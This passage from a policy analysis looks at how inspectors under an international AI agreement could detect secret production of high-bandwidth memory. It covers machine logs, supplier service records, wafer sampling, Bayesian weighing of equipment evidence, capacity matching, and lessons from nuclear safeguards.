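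Service records cover a machine only while the supplier services it. The owner of a simple grinder can maintain it without help, and a secondhand dealer may resell it without telling Disco. Export controls cause a larger loss of information. American citizens and companies may not service restricted equipment at advanced Chinese plants, so the American suppliers' knowledge of the most interesting sites is already going out of date. If the MATCH Act also ended support for machines already delivered, those machines would be harder to run, which may help a government that wants to slow China's chip industry. But it would also make verification harder by removing some of the last outsiders who see the machines.

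Chinese suppliers will hold more of these records over time. Patel and colleagues expected AMEC to take much of the Chinese market for simpler etchers whatever Western governments did. They report that plants often install a domestic machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both until the domestic one catches up. A foreign supplier's service file for such a plant could be accurate but describe a machine that the plant now keeps mainly for comparison.

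### Machine logs

Most 300 mm machines report to the plant's central computer through a common industry interface. A typical record gives the wafer's identity, the recipe, the chamber, and the start and finish times. Inspectors can use these logs to check whether a machine worked more than its owner admits.

Plasma etchers count the hours for which the plasma has been on, because it wears out parts that the owner has to replace. In the earlier calculation each HBM wafer needed 7.9 minutes of via etching, so the small programme would add

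240 × 7.9 ÷ 60 ≈ 32 hours.

If a sensor plant's wafer records account for 200 plasma hours in a month but the chamber's counter has advanced by 232, the operator needs to explain the other 32 hours. They might come from cleaning cycles or failed tests, and the counter cannot show which wafers were in the chamber. In a fully used via etcher, where a chamber normally runs 487 hours a month, a 32-hour discrepancy would be under 7%.

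Someone could cheat by resetting the counter or swapping the control computer, but they would also have to change the plant's central records, the orders for replacement parts and the supplier's last service report to match. Changing all of these is much easier at a plant that services its own machines and buys its parts from a friendly domestic supplier. A treaty could make it harder by requiring machines to send a sealed copy of each day's log to a store that the owner cannot edit. For this comparison, the copy would need only times, wafer numbers and plasma hours, so it could leave out recipes.

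### The 1% rule for memory stacks

Logs are useful for accounting only if someone decides how closely the numbers have to agree. The 2024 rule sets such a limit for finished HBM.

The rule restricts sales of HBM itself to China, with an exception for older types. An American or allied company may send older HBM to a Chinese packaging plant for use in chips that fall below the limits for AI processors. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant. Unless an American or allied company owns that plant, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, which compares the number of stacks inside them with the number shipped.

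If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before sending on the chips or shipping more memory to the same designer or plant. If it cannot, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report the quantities, the companies involved and what it has done about the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about ten reports a year.

Under the rule's text, the country-wide restriction on HBM begins at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every stack then in production exceeded. CSIS puts the threshold at 3.3, but in the rule that figure is the upper limit for the exception. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through under strict conditions, so the practical result is close to what CSIS describes.

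If 5% of a packaging plant's chips fail and it throws them away, every batch will exceed the 1% limit, so the plant has to send back the failures as well. The limit still allows large losses at high volumes. A plant that handled 800,000 stacks could lose 8,000 of them, enough for the small programme's 1,000 processors, without triggering a report.

The same idea would work better for wafers inside an HBM plant, because a wafer is still one wafer however few of its dies work. At a plant processing 10,000 wafers a month, 1% is 100 wafers. Someone who took 90 a month would stay under the limit and have the 240 wafers within three months. The remedy is to add up the differences over time. Suppose honest counting errors are typically 50 wafers a month, in either direction. Over a year they partly cancel, and the typical total is

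50 × √12 ≈ 173 wafers,

while steady theft of 90 a month adds up to 1,080. Nuclear inspectors track missing material over time for the same reason. The weakness is that the method needs a trustworthy count at both ends. The HBM exception has one because the exporter counts the stacks before they leave and again when they return. In an HBM plant the same company would make both counts unless a verifier controlled one of them.

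### Visits and wafer samples

An inspector who has a wafer to examine can usually identify it. An X-ray shows copper vias inside a finished die without revealing much of the circuit, and earlier sections described several other quick tests. The main difficulty is getting access to the right wafer.

If a plant mixed 240 HBM wafers evenly into a month's output of 10,000, then 2.4% of its wafers would be HBM. The chance that a random sample of n wafers contains at least one is about

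1 − (1 − 0.024)ⁿ,

which is 70% for 50 wafers and 91% for 100. Those are good odds for a day's work. But they assume that the inspector can draw from the whole month's output, and most of it will have left the plant. A plant that put samples aside for the inspector would hardly include the HBM.

A cheat would also process the wafers within a short period. If all 240 went through thinning and backside work in ten days, an inspector visiting on one random day of the year would have a 3% chance of finding them there. Twelve random visits would raise that to about 28%, if the plant got no warning.

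A sealed camera at the debonder would do better, because it runs every day and every core wafer in conventional HBM passes through a debonder. It would miss production at a plant that bonds whole wafers permanently, and cameras can't help at sites the verifier doesn't know about.

### What a treaty could add

Much of this record comes from export control, but a treaty could work differently. American officials can check a machine in a Chinese plant only if the Chinese government allows it. Parties to a treaty could agree, as a condition of membership, to allow inspections and provide copies of logs and installation reports. They could also require their own toolmakers to report deliveries. Delivery reports would add the most, because they would cover AMEC, NAURA and other Chinese suppliers whose deliveries foreign licensing offices cannot track.

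Incentives would differ under a treaty too. Under export control, a Chinese company that admits to making advanced memory loses its suppliers, so even a company with no interest in secret AI projects has a reason to lie. If declaring an HBM line allowed its owner to keep buying machines and getting them repaired, many of the shell companies and renamed processes would have no purpose. The evasion since 2022 is therefore strong evidence that buyers can evade controls, but weaker evidence that they would do so under a treaty. A treaty would not remove a government's own reasons for wanting hidden AI memory, however, and its companies have had years of practice at evasion.

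The treaty would also need a starting inventory to account for the stockpiled machines. Each country could declare its via etchers, reveal etchers, bonders and debonders by serial number, and the verifier could compare that list with everything the suppliers had ever delivered. If the suppliers had delivered 60 debonders and the country declared 57, the verifier could reasonably ask for proof that the other three had been scrapped or sold, because a single debonder would be enough for the small programme.

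The comparison is reliable only if the suppliers' lists are complete. A state-owned toolmaker could leave the three machines out of its list of deliveries, and the totals would then agree. Its own purchases might reveal the omission if it still bought the lasers for its debonders abroad and had paid for three more than it could account for.

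## Judging the whole set of tools together

A complete set of tools is better evidence of HBM production than any single tool because one innocent explanation has to account for the whole set. A motion-sensor maker can explain why it owns a deep silicon etcher, and a power-device maker can explain its grinder, but neither could easily explain also having a debonder and a reveal etcher, with all the tools made for 300 mm wafers. However, interposer production, stacked server memory production and some research need all the same machines, so the strength of the evidence depends on how common those activities are.

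### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence at a plant that makes AI memory, divided by the probability of finding it at a plant that doesn't.

Suppose that the odds for a certain plant start at 1 to 20. That means one plant like it secretly makes HBM for every twenty that do not, a probability of about 5%. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for a via etcher, 1.2 for a grinder, 3 for a temporary bonder and 10 for a reveal etcher. These figures are only illustrative. If the four tools were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply:

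1.5 × 1.2 × 3 × 10 = 54.

The odds would rise to 54 to 20, or 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. With the reveal etcher alone, the probability would have been 33%.

But multiplying the ratios counts the same fact several times, because the tools are not independent. A lawful plant with a reveal etcher is much more likely than other lawful plants to have a temporary bonder, since interposer makers usually need both.

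Counting plants makes the error easier to see. Imagine 315 plants, 15 of which secretly make HBM and own all four tools.

| Tools | Secret HBM plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 15 | 300 |
| Via etcher | 15 | 200 |
| Grinder | 15 | 250 |
| Temporary bonder | 15 | 100 |
| Reveal etcher | 15 | 30 |
| All four, if the tools were independent | 15 | 5.6 |
| All four, if most owners of reveal etchers have the rest | 15 | 20 |

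These counts give the same four ratios as before. If the tools were independent, only five or six of the other plants would have all four. But if 20 of the 30 lawful plants with reveal etchers also have the other three tools, the joint likelihood ratio is 300 ÷ 20 = 15. The verifier would then find 35 plants with all four tools, 15 of which make HBM, so the probability that any one of them makes HBM is 43%.

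In the worst case, all 30 would have the other tools. The joint ratio would then be 10, the same as for the reveal etcher alone, so finding the other three machines would add no evidence.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio.

| Odds before | Reveal etcher alone (ratio 10) | Full set (ratio 15) | Full set, wrongly treated as independent (ratio 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 5% | 7% | 21% |
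| 1 to 20 | 33% | 43% | 73% |
| 1 to 5 | 67% | 75% | 92% |

If the starting odds of AI-memory production are 1 to 20 and the verifier already knows about the reveal etcher, finding the other three tools raises the probability by only ten percentage points. Even a complete list of machines is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Missed detections can be dependent too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends combining imperfect methods so that each covers the gaps in the others. This works only if the methods miss different things. Suppose customs records miss each of the four tools 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, the records would miss all four less than 1% of the time. But a state that buys all four from domestic suppliers leaves no customs record of any of them. A wafer sample or an interview with a technician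 would probably add more to one customs record than a second customs record would.

### How HBM differs from the other products

The next table compares five kinds of production line. Bold marks the cells that usually distinguish a product from HBM. The entries describe common practice, and some designs differ.

| Step | HBM | Interposer | Stacked image sensor | MEMS | Power device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
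| Wafer diameter | 300 mm | 300 mm | Mostly 300 mm | **Mostly 150 or 200 mm** | 200 or 300 mm |
| Circuits on the incoming wafer | DRAM, and base dies | **Often none** | **Pixels and logic, rarely DRAM** | **Sensor structures** | **Power transistors** |
| Deep etching | Round vias about 5 µm wide | **Round vias 10–11 µm wide** | **Isolation trenches, some vias** | **Slots and cavities** | **Long trenches, or none** |
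| Copper-filled vias | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | **No** |
| Support for thinning | Removable carrier | Removable carrier, or none | **Second wafer that stays on** | Tape or carrier | Rim, tape or carrier |
| Final thickness | 30–50 µm | **100–200 µm** | **2–6 µm** | **Usually over 100 µm** | 20–120 µm |
| Reveal etch | Yes | Yes, or grinding to the copper | **Usually no** | **No** | **No** |
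| Work on the back | Insulation and pads | Insulation, pads or bumps | **Colour filters and lenses** | Varies | **Continuous metal layer** |
| Stacking | Memory dies on a base die | **Chips side by side** | **Whole wafers** | **Often only a cap** | **Usually none** |
| Final test | Memory test | **Wiring test** | **Response to light** | **Response to movement or sound** | **High voltage and current** |

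Interposers and HBM share most of the production steps that need special machines. They differ mainly in the circuits on the wafers, the width of the vias and the final thickness of the silicon. A verifier usually has to examine wafers or wafer records to tell the two apart, and finding another of the listed machines rarely helps.

Stacked server memory isn't in the table because it would match HBM in almost every row. However, it has far fewer data channels, so its dies usually have hundreds of vias rather than thousands. One of its DRAM dies also does the job of HBM's separate base die, and it leaves the plant in an ordinary package with solder balls underneath.

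### Testing the explanations that remain

In the example, 20 lawful plants own the full set. Suppose that twelve belong to packaging companies that make interposers, five are research centres and three make server memory. The table applies four tests in turn and assumes, for now, that every secret HBM plant passes them all.

| Test | Secret HBM plants left | Other plants left | Probability of HBM |
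|---|---|---|---|
| All four tools | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 300 mm tools at every step | 15 | 18 | 45% |
| Regular supply of DRAM wafers | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| Stacking bonders and memory testers | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| HBM's die size and via layout on a sampled wafer | 15 | 1 | 94% |

The wafer-size test removes two research centres that have a 300 mm etcher but a 200 mm bonder. The last remaining plant is a research centre working on experimental HBM. Whether it has broken the agreement depends on how much it makes and what it has declared.

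Checking whether a plant receives DRAM wafers rules out the most plants. Interposer makers receive finished memory stacks, so they do not need DRAM wafers. The exception in the example is a company that also packages ordinary memory and so needs DRAM wafers. An inspector could check that company's wafers with an infrared microscope, which can image through silicon. Unlike ordinary DRAM wafers, HBM wafers arrive with copper vias already buried in them.

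Few companies make DRAM, so a verifier could also monitor the wafers leaving their plants. But checking whether a site has a supply of DRAM wafers is useless at a DRAM plant that finishes its own HBM, because every DRAM plant has those wafers.

Secret plants will not pass every test so reliably. Suppose that five of the 15 HBM plants hide their DRAM supply. Then 10 of the 16 plants with a visible supply would make HBM (63%), as would 5 of the 17 without one (29%). Failing to find DRAM wafers should therefore lower a verifier's suspicion of a plant but not rule it out.

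### Matching capacity across the steps

Each step in a production line needs enough machines to handle the same flow of wafers, so the tools in a plant should have roughly matching capacities if they all belong to one line. Their capacities probably won't match if the plant acquired them for unrelated products.

The table uses the machine speeds from earlier sections. It compares a plant built to make HBM from 25,000 wafers a month with a plant that has the same types of tools in different numbers.

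| Step | Wafers a month per machine | HBM plant: machines | Capacity | Mixed plant: machines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via etching (chambers) | 3,700 | 7 | 25,900 | 7 | 25,900 |
| Grinding | 9,200 | 3 | 27,600 | 12 | 110,400 |
| Reveal etching (chambers) | 3,700 | 7 | 25,900 | 2 | 7,400 |
| Debonding | 15,300 | 2 | 30,600 | 1 | 15,300 |

The HBM plant's capacities all lie between 25,900 and 30,600 wafers a month, which would be an odd coincidence if its tools served different products. The mixed plant could make HBM from at most 7,400 wafers a month by the standard method, because its reveal etchers cannot handle more. Its remaining via etchers and grinders probably serve other products, such as silicon capacitors and flash memory. The step with the least capacity therefore sets an upper limit on HBM output, and the verifier can use that limit even without knowing what the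 plant makes.

An interposer line's tools would also have matching capacities, but the line would need more etch chambers relative to its other tools than an HBM line does. Its vias are about twice as deep as HBM vias, so each wafer spends longer in the etcher. At 7 µm a minute, a chamber that cuts vias 110 µm deep processes about 2,100 wafers a month, so a line for 25,000 wafers a month needs twelve chambers. Those twelve chambers could process 44,400 wafers a month with HBM vias, far more than the line's three grinders and two debonders could handle. A plant with this mix of tools looks more like an interposer line, although an HBM maker with slow etchers would also need extra chambers.

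Companies also buy machines early or keep old ones, but spare via capacity is less likely when demand is high. Patel, Xie and Koch (2024) report in *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* that making vias was a bottleneck for both HBM and the interposers in TSMC's AI-chip packages. Samsung's bonders, by contrast, were underused and would have made the comparison unreliable.

Wafer counts are better than capacities because they measure use. If the via etchers processed 25,000 wafers, slightly fewer should reach the reveal etcher, and slightly fewer still should reach the debonder. The verifier has to allow for the weeks between via etching and reveal etching, when the DRAM plant builds the upper wiring. If a line grows by 10% a month and the delay is two months, the reveal etcher will process about 17% fewer wafers than the via etcher in the same month, even if no wafers are missing.

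Wafer numbers are better evidence than a list of tools. A large company might use a via etcher, a grinder, a reveal etcher and a debonder for four different products, and its equipment list would look the same as that of an HBM line. If the same wafer numbers appear in the logs of all four tools, the tools belong to one sequence.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have combined evidence from dual-use equipment for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps an internal reference work called the Physical Model. It covers the nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mining to waste handling. *Integrating IAEA’s Physical Model with JRC’s The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) describes how the model works.

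Each volume covers one step, such as enriching uranium, and all the processes that could carry it out. For each process, experts list indicators under headings such as specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, research and training, and waste products. They grade each indicator as strong, medium or weak, and occasionally "less than weak", according to how specific it is to that process. Versino and colleagues linked the lists to export-control rules and customs codes, so an analyst who finds an item in trade data can look up what it might be for.

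Analysts use the Physical Model to judge whether the equipment they see fits the activities and scale a country has declared, according to *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA Department* (Reed and Feldman, 2021). This is the nuclear version of capacity matching. Analysts also use the model to map the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon and to see which steps the known indicators fit.

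Reed and Feldman, who work at two American national laboratories, would grade an indicator on how necessary it is as well as how specific it is. A country can make the rotors of a gas centrifuge from a special steel or from carbon fibre, so neither material is essential. They would also record whether an indicator points to building a plant or running one. A machine that winds carbon fibre suggests that someone is making centrifuges, but nobody would expect to find it in a working enrichment plant.

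Necessity and specificity come apart for HBM as well. The grades below are judgements in the style of the Physical Model.

| Indicator | Specific to HBM? | Necessary for HBM? |
|---|---|---|
| Grinder | Less than weak | Almost always |
| Via etcher | Weak | Almost always |
| Temporary bonder and debonder | Medium | Usually, unless the plant stacks whole wafers |
| Reveal etcher | Strong | No, since wet etching or polishing can replace it |
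| Supply of DRAM wafers | Medium | Always |
| Wafer with HBM's die size and via layout | Very strong | Always for standard HBM |

Finding a specific indicator is useful for raising suspicion, and failing to find a necessary one is useful for removing it. Suppose that 70% of HBM plants own a reveal etcher, against 7% of other plants. Finding one multiplies the odds that a plant makes HBM by ten, but finding none only divides them by about three. If 99% of HBM plants and 83% of other plants own a grinder, finding one hardly changes the odds, while finding none divides them by about seventeen, unless a contractor grinds the plant's wafers.

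Ruan, Liu and Carchon (2002), in *Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the indicator information in nuclear safeguards applications*, propose a way to combine the Physical Model's indicators. They divide a country's nuclear activities into levels, grade the evidence in words and build the overall judgement from the lower levels. A similar structure would suit HBM. A verifier could group the grinder, the bonder and the reveal etcher and count them as one indicator, since an interposer line explains all three.

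### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors have a test that chip inspectors cannot copy. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* says the analysis can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. It can also show whether the uranium was enriched, whether the material has been in a reactor and how old it is. Stephan Vogt, head of the agency's sample laboratory, told the IAEA's magazine that cleaning a nuclear plant always leaves some specks behind.

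Swipe tests work in nuclear inspections because enrichment and reactors change the mix of isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of an element. Etching and grinding leave that mix essentially unchanged. Dust from an HBM line consists of silicon, copper, oxides and traces of glue, and an inspector would find the same materials at an interposer line. If a plant stopped making HBM last year and removed the wafers, a swipe test could not reveal that it had made HBM.

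Discarded dies are the closest thing to lasting evidence. At CXMT's yields, the 500 wafers that the small secret programme needs would produce roughly 170,000 faulty dies. A fragment one millimetre square from a part of a die where vias are dense could contain about 600 of them, enough to measure their width and spacing. But the plant can crush the faulty dies, and crushed silicon looks the same whatever it came from.

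The IAEA's safeguards glossary also sets a fixed "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement has no equivalent fixed amount, because the number of memory stacks needed for a violation keeps falling.

Despite its advantages, the nuclear system repeatedly missed undeclared sites when it looked mainly at declared ones, according to Baker's (2023) *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, although every weapons programme concerned ended or came to light before it produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure, but Baker counts few known attempts to cheat it. To find undeclared sites, inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors using an equipment model for HBM would probably need such tips too, because the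 model can help them interpret a suspicious plant but not find one.

### When the steps are at different sites

A state could evade a search for complete sets of tools by making the vias at a DRAM plant and leaving the later steps to a packaging company, as some lawful companies already do.

The IAEA plans for the same problem by assessing each country as a whole. Its glossary describes a route to a weapon in which a country diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant and turns it into metal at an undeclared one.

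Pooling the tools from every plant in a country would be too crude for chips, because any country with a large chip industry has all four tools somewhere. If 25 plants have suitable via etchers and 15 others have debonders and reveal etchers, there are 375 possible pairs. The verifier therefore needs evidence that links two particular plants, such as wafer shipments, a common owner or a packaging company with only one customer.

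Moving the via etcher to another site would weaken the verifier's evidence only a little, because the packaging plant would still be conspicuous. Once the wafer is thin, it has to travel on a carrier or a film frame, so it makes sense to keep the grinder, reveal etcher and debonder together. In the 315-plant example, between 20 and 30 lawful plants own those tools, so the likelihood ratio is still between 10 and 15 without the via etcher.

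Splitting the line also leaves the DRAM plant etching more wafers than it reveals, and the packaging plant revealing more than it etches. If both gaps are 10,000 wafers a month, the verifier has good reason to ask whether wafers travel between the plants. The packaging company would have to say who supplies the wafers that arrive with buried vias. It could invent a customer, but that customer would need a plant capable of making such wafers.

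### Research lines and small programmes

A research centre may own the full set for good reasons. But the tools GINTI lists at Tohoku University include no stacking bonder or memory tester. A centre that wanted to make working HBM could add both, or send its thinned dies elsewhere.

Repetition distinguishes production from research better than equipment does. Researchers change the pattern, the recipe or the material from batch to batch to compare results. To make 8,000 stacks, a centre would have to put at least 240 wafers with the same few via patterns through nearly identical recipes. An inspector could see this repetition in the logs without knowing anything about the circuits.

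Capacity matching cannot detect a small programme elsewhere. Processing 240 wafers would keep one via chamber, one grinder, one reveal chamber and one debonder each busy for only 2% to 7% of a month, so their capacities give no information about the flow. The programme's 8,000 stacks would not stand out in national figures either, because they would be less than 1% of the total even if China made only a million stacks in 2026. A commercially trivial quantity can still matter. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's AI-chip output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that would be far more than a programme of 1,000 processors needs.

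A full set of tools for 300 mm wafers is suspicious at a plant with little declared work, even if the tools are idle. The verifier can also check packaging lines, because the 8,000 stacks must be attached to interposers beside processors. If a line uses more stacks than its declared suppliers delivered, the discrepancy could reveal the programme even if the memory plant stays hidden.

A government that needs only 1,000 processors may not make memory at all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The other 4.5 million are untraced and already contain their memory. While so many chips remain untraced, buying or diverting some of them is easier than building a secret HBM line, so a verifier should start with a lower estimate of the odds that a small line exists. The verifier should raise that estimate if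 an agreement succeeds in accounting for existing chips.

### When the process changes

The likelihood ratios apply to how HBM is made today. If five of the 15 secret plants in the example bonded whole wafers and had no temporary bonder or reveal etcher, the ratio for the full set would fall from 15 to 10, and the probability from 43% to 33%. Those five would also be among the 285 plants that lacked the full set, which nobody was checking.

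Reed and Feldman's earlier paper, *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (2017), notes that the IAEA's experts expected to review and update their model periodically, but the updates were slow. In 2013, Versino and colleagues listed four volumes that still dated from 1999, one of them under revision. Uranium enrichment changes slowly enough that such delays are tolerable. A new generation of HBM arrives every two or three years, so a verifier would need to revise the list at least that often and study experimental methods before any factory adopts them.

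A new process creates its own signs of production. Hybrid bonding would still require vias in the stacked dies, as Patel and colleagues explain. It also needs extremely clean air, because a particle one micrometre high can leave a gap 10 mm across, nearly the width of an HBM4 die. Most packaging companies would have to build new cleanrooms, which are expensive and hard to hide from the contractors who build them. A plant that bonds whole wafers needs permanent bonders, and the dies must be the same size on every wafer in the stack. The plant still needs DRAM wafers and a way to test memory.

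Owning all four tools can become stronger evidence of HBM production because of changes elsewhere in the industry, even if HBM production stays the same. Patel and colleagues report that some AI-chip designers were moving to a version of TSMC's packaging without vias in the interposer, partly to save money. If eight of the twelve interposer makers in the example did the same and sold their via tools, only 12 lawful plants would own the full set. The probability that a plant with all four tools makes HBM would then rise from 43% to 56%.
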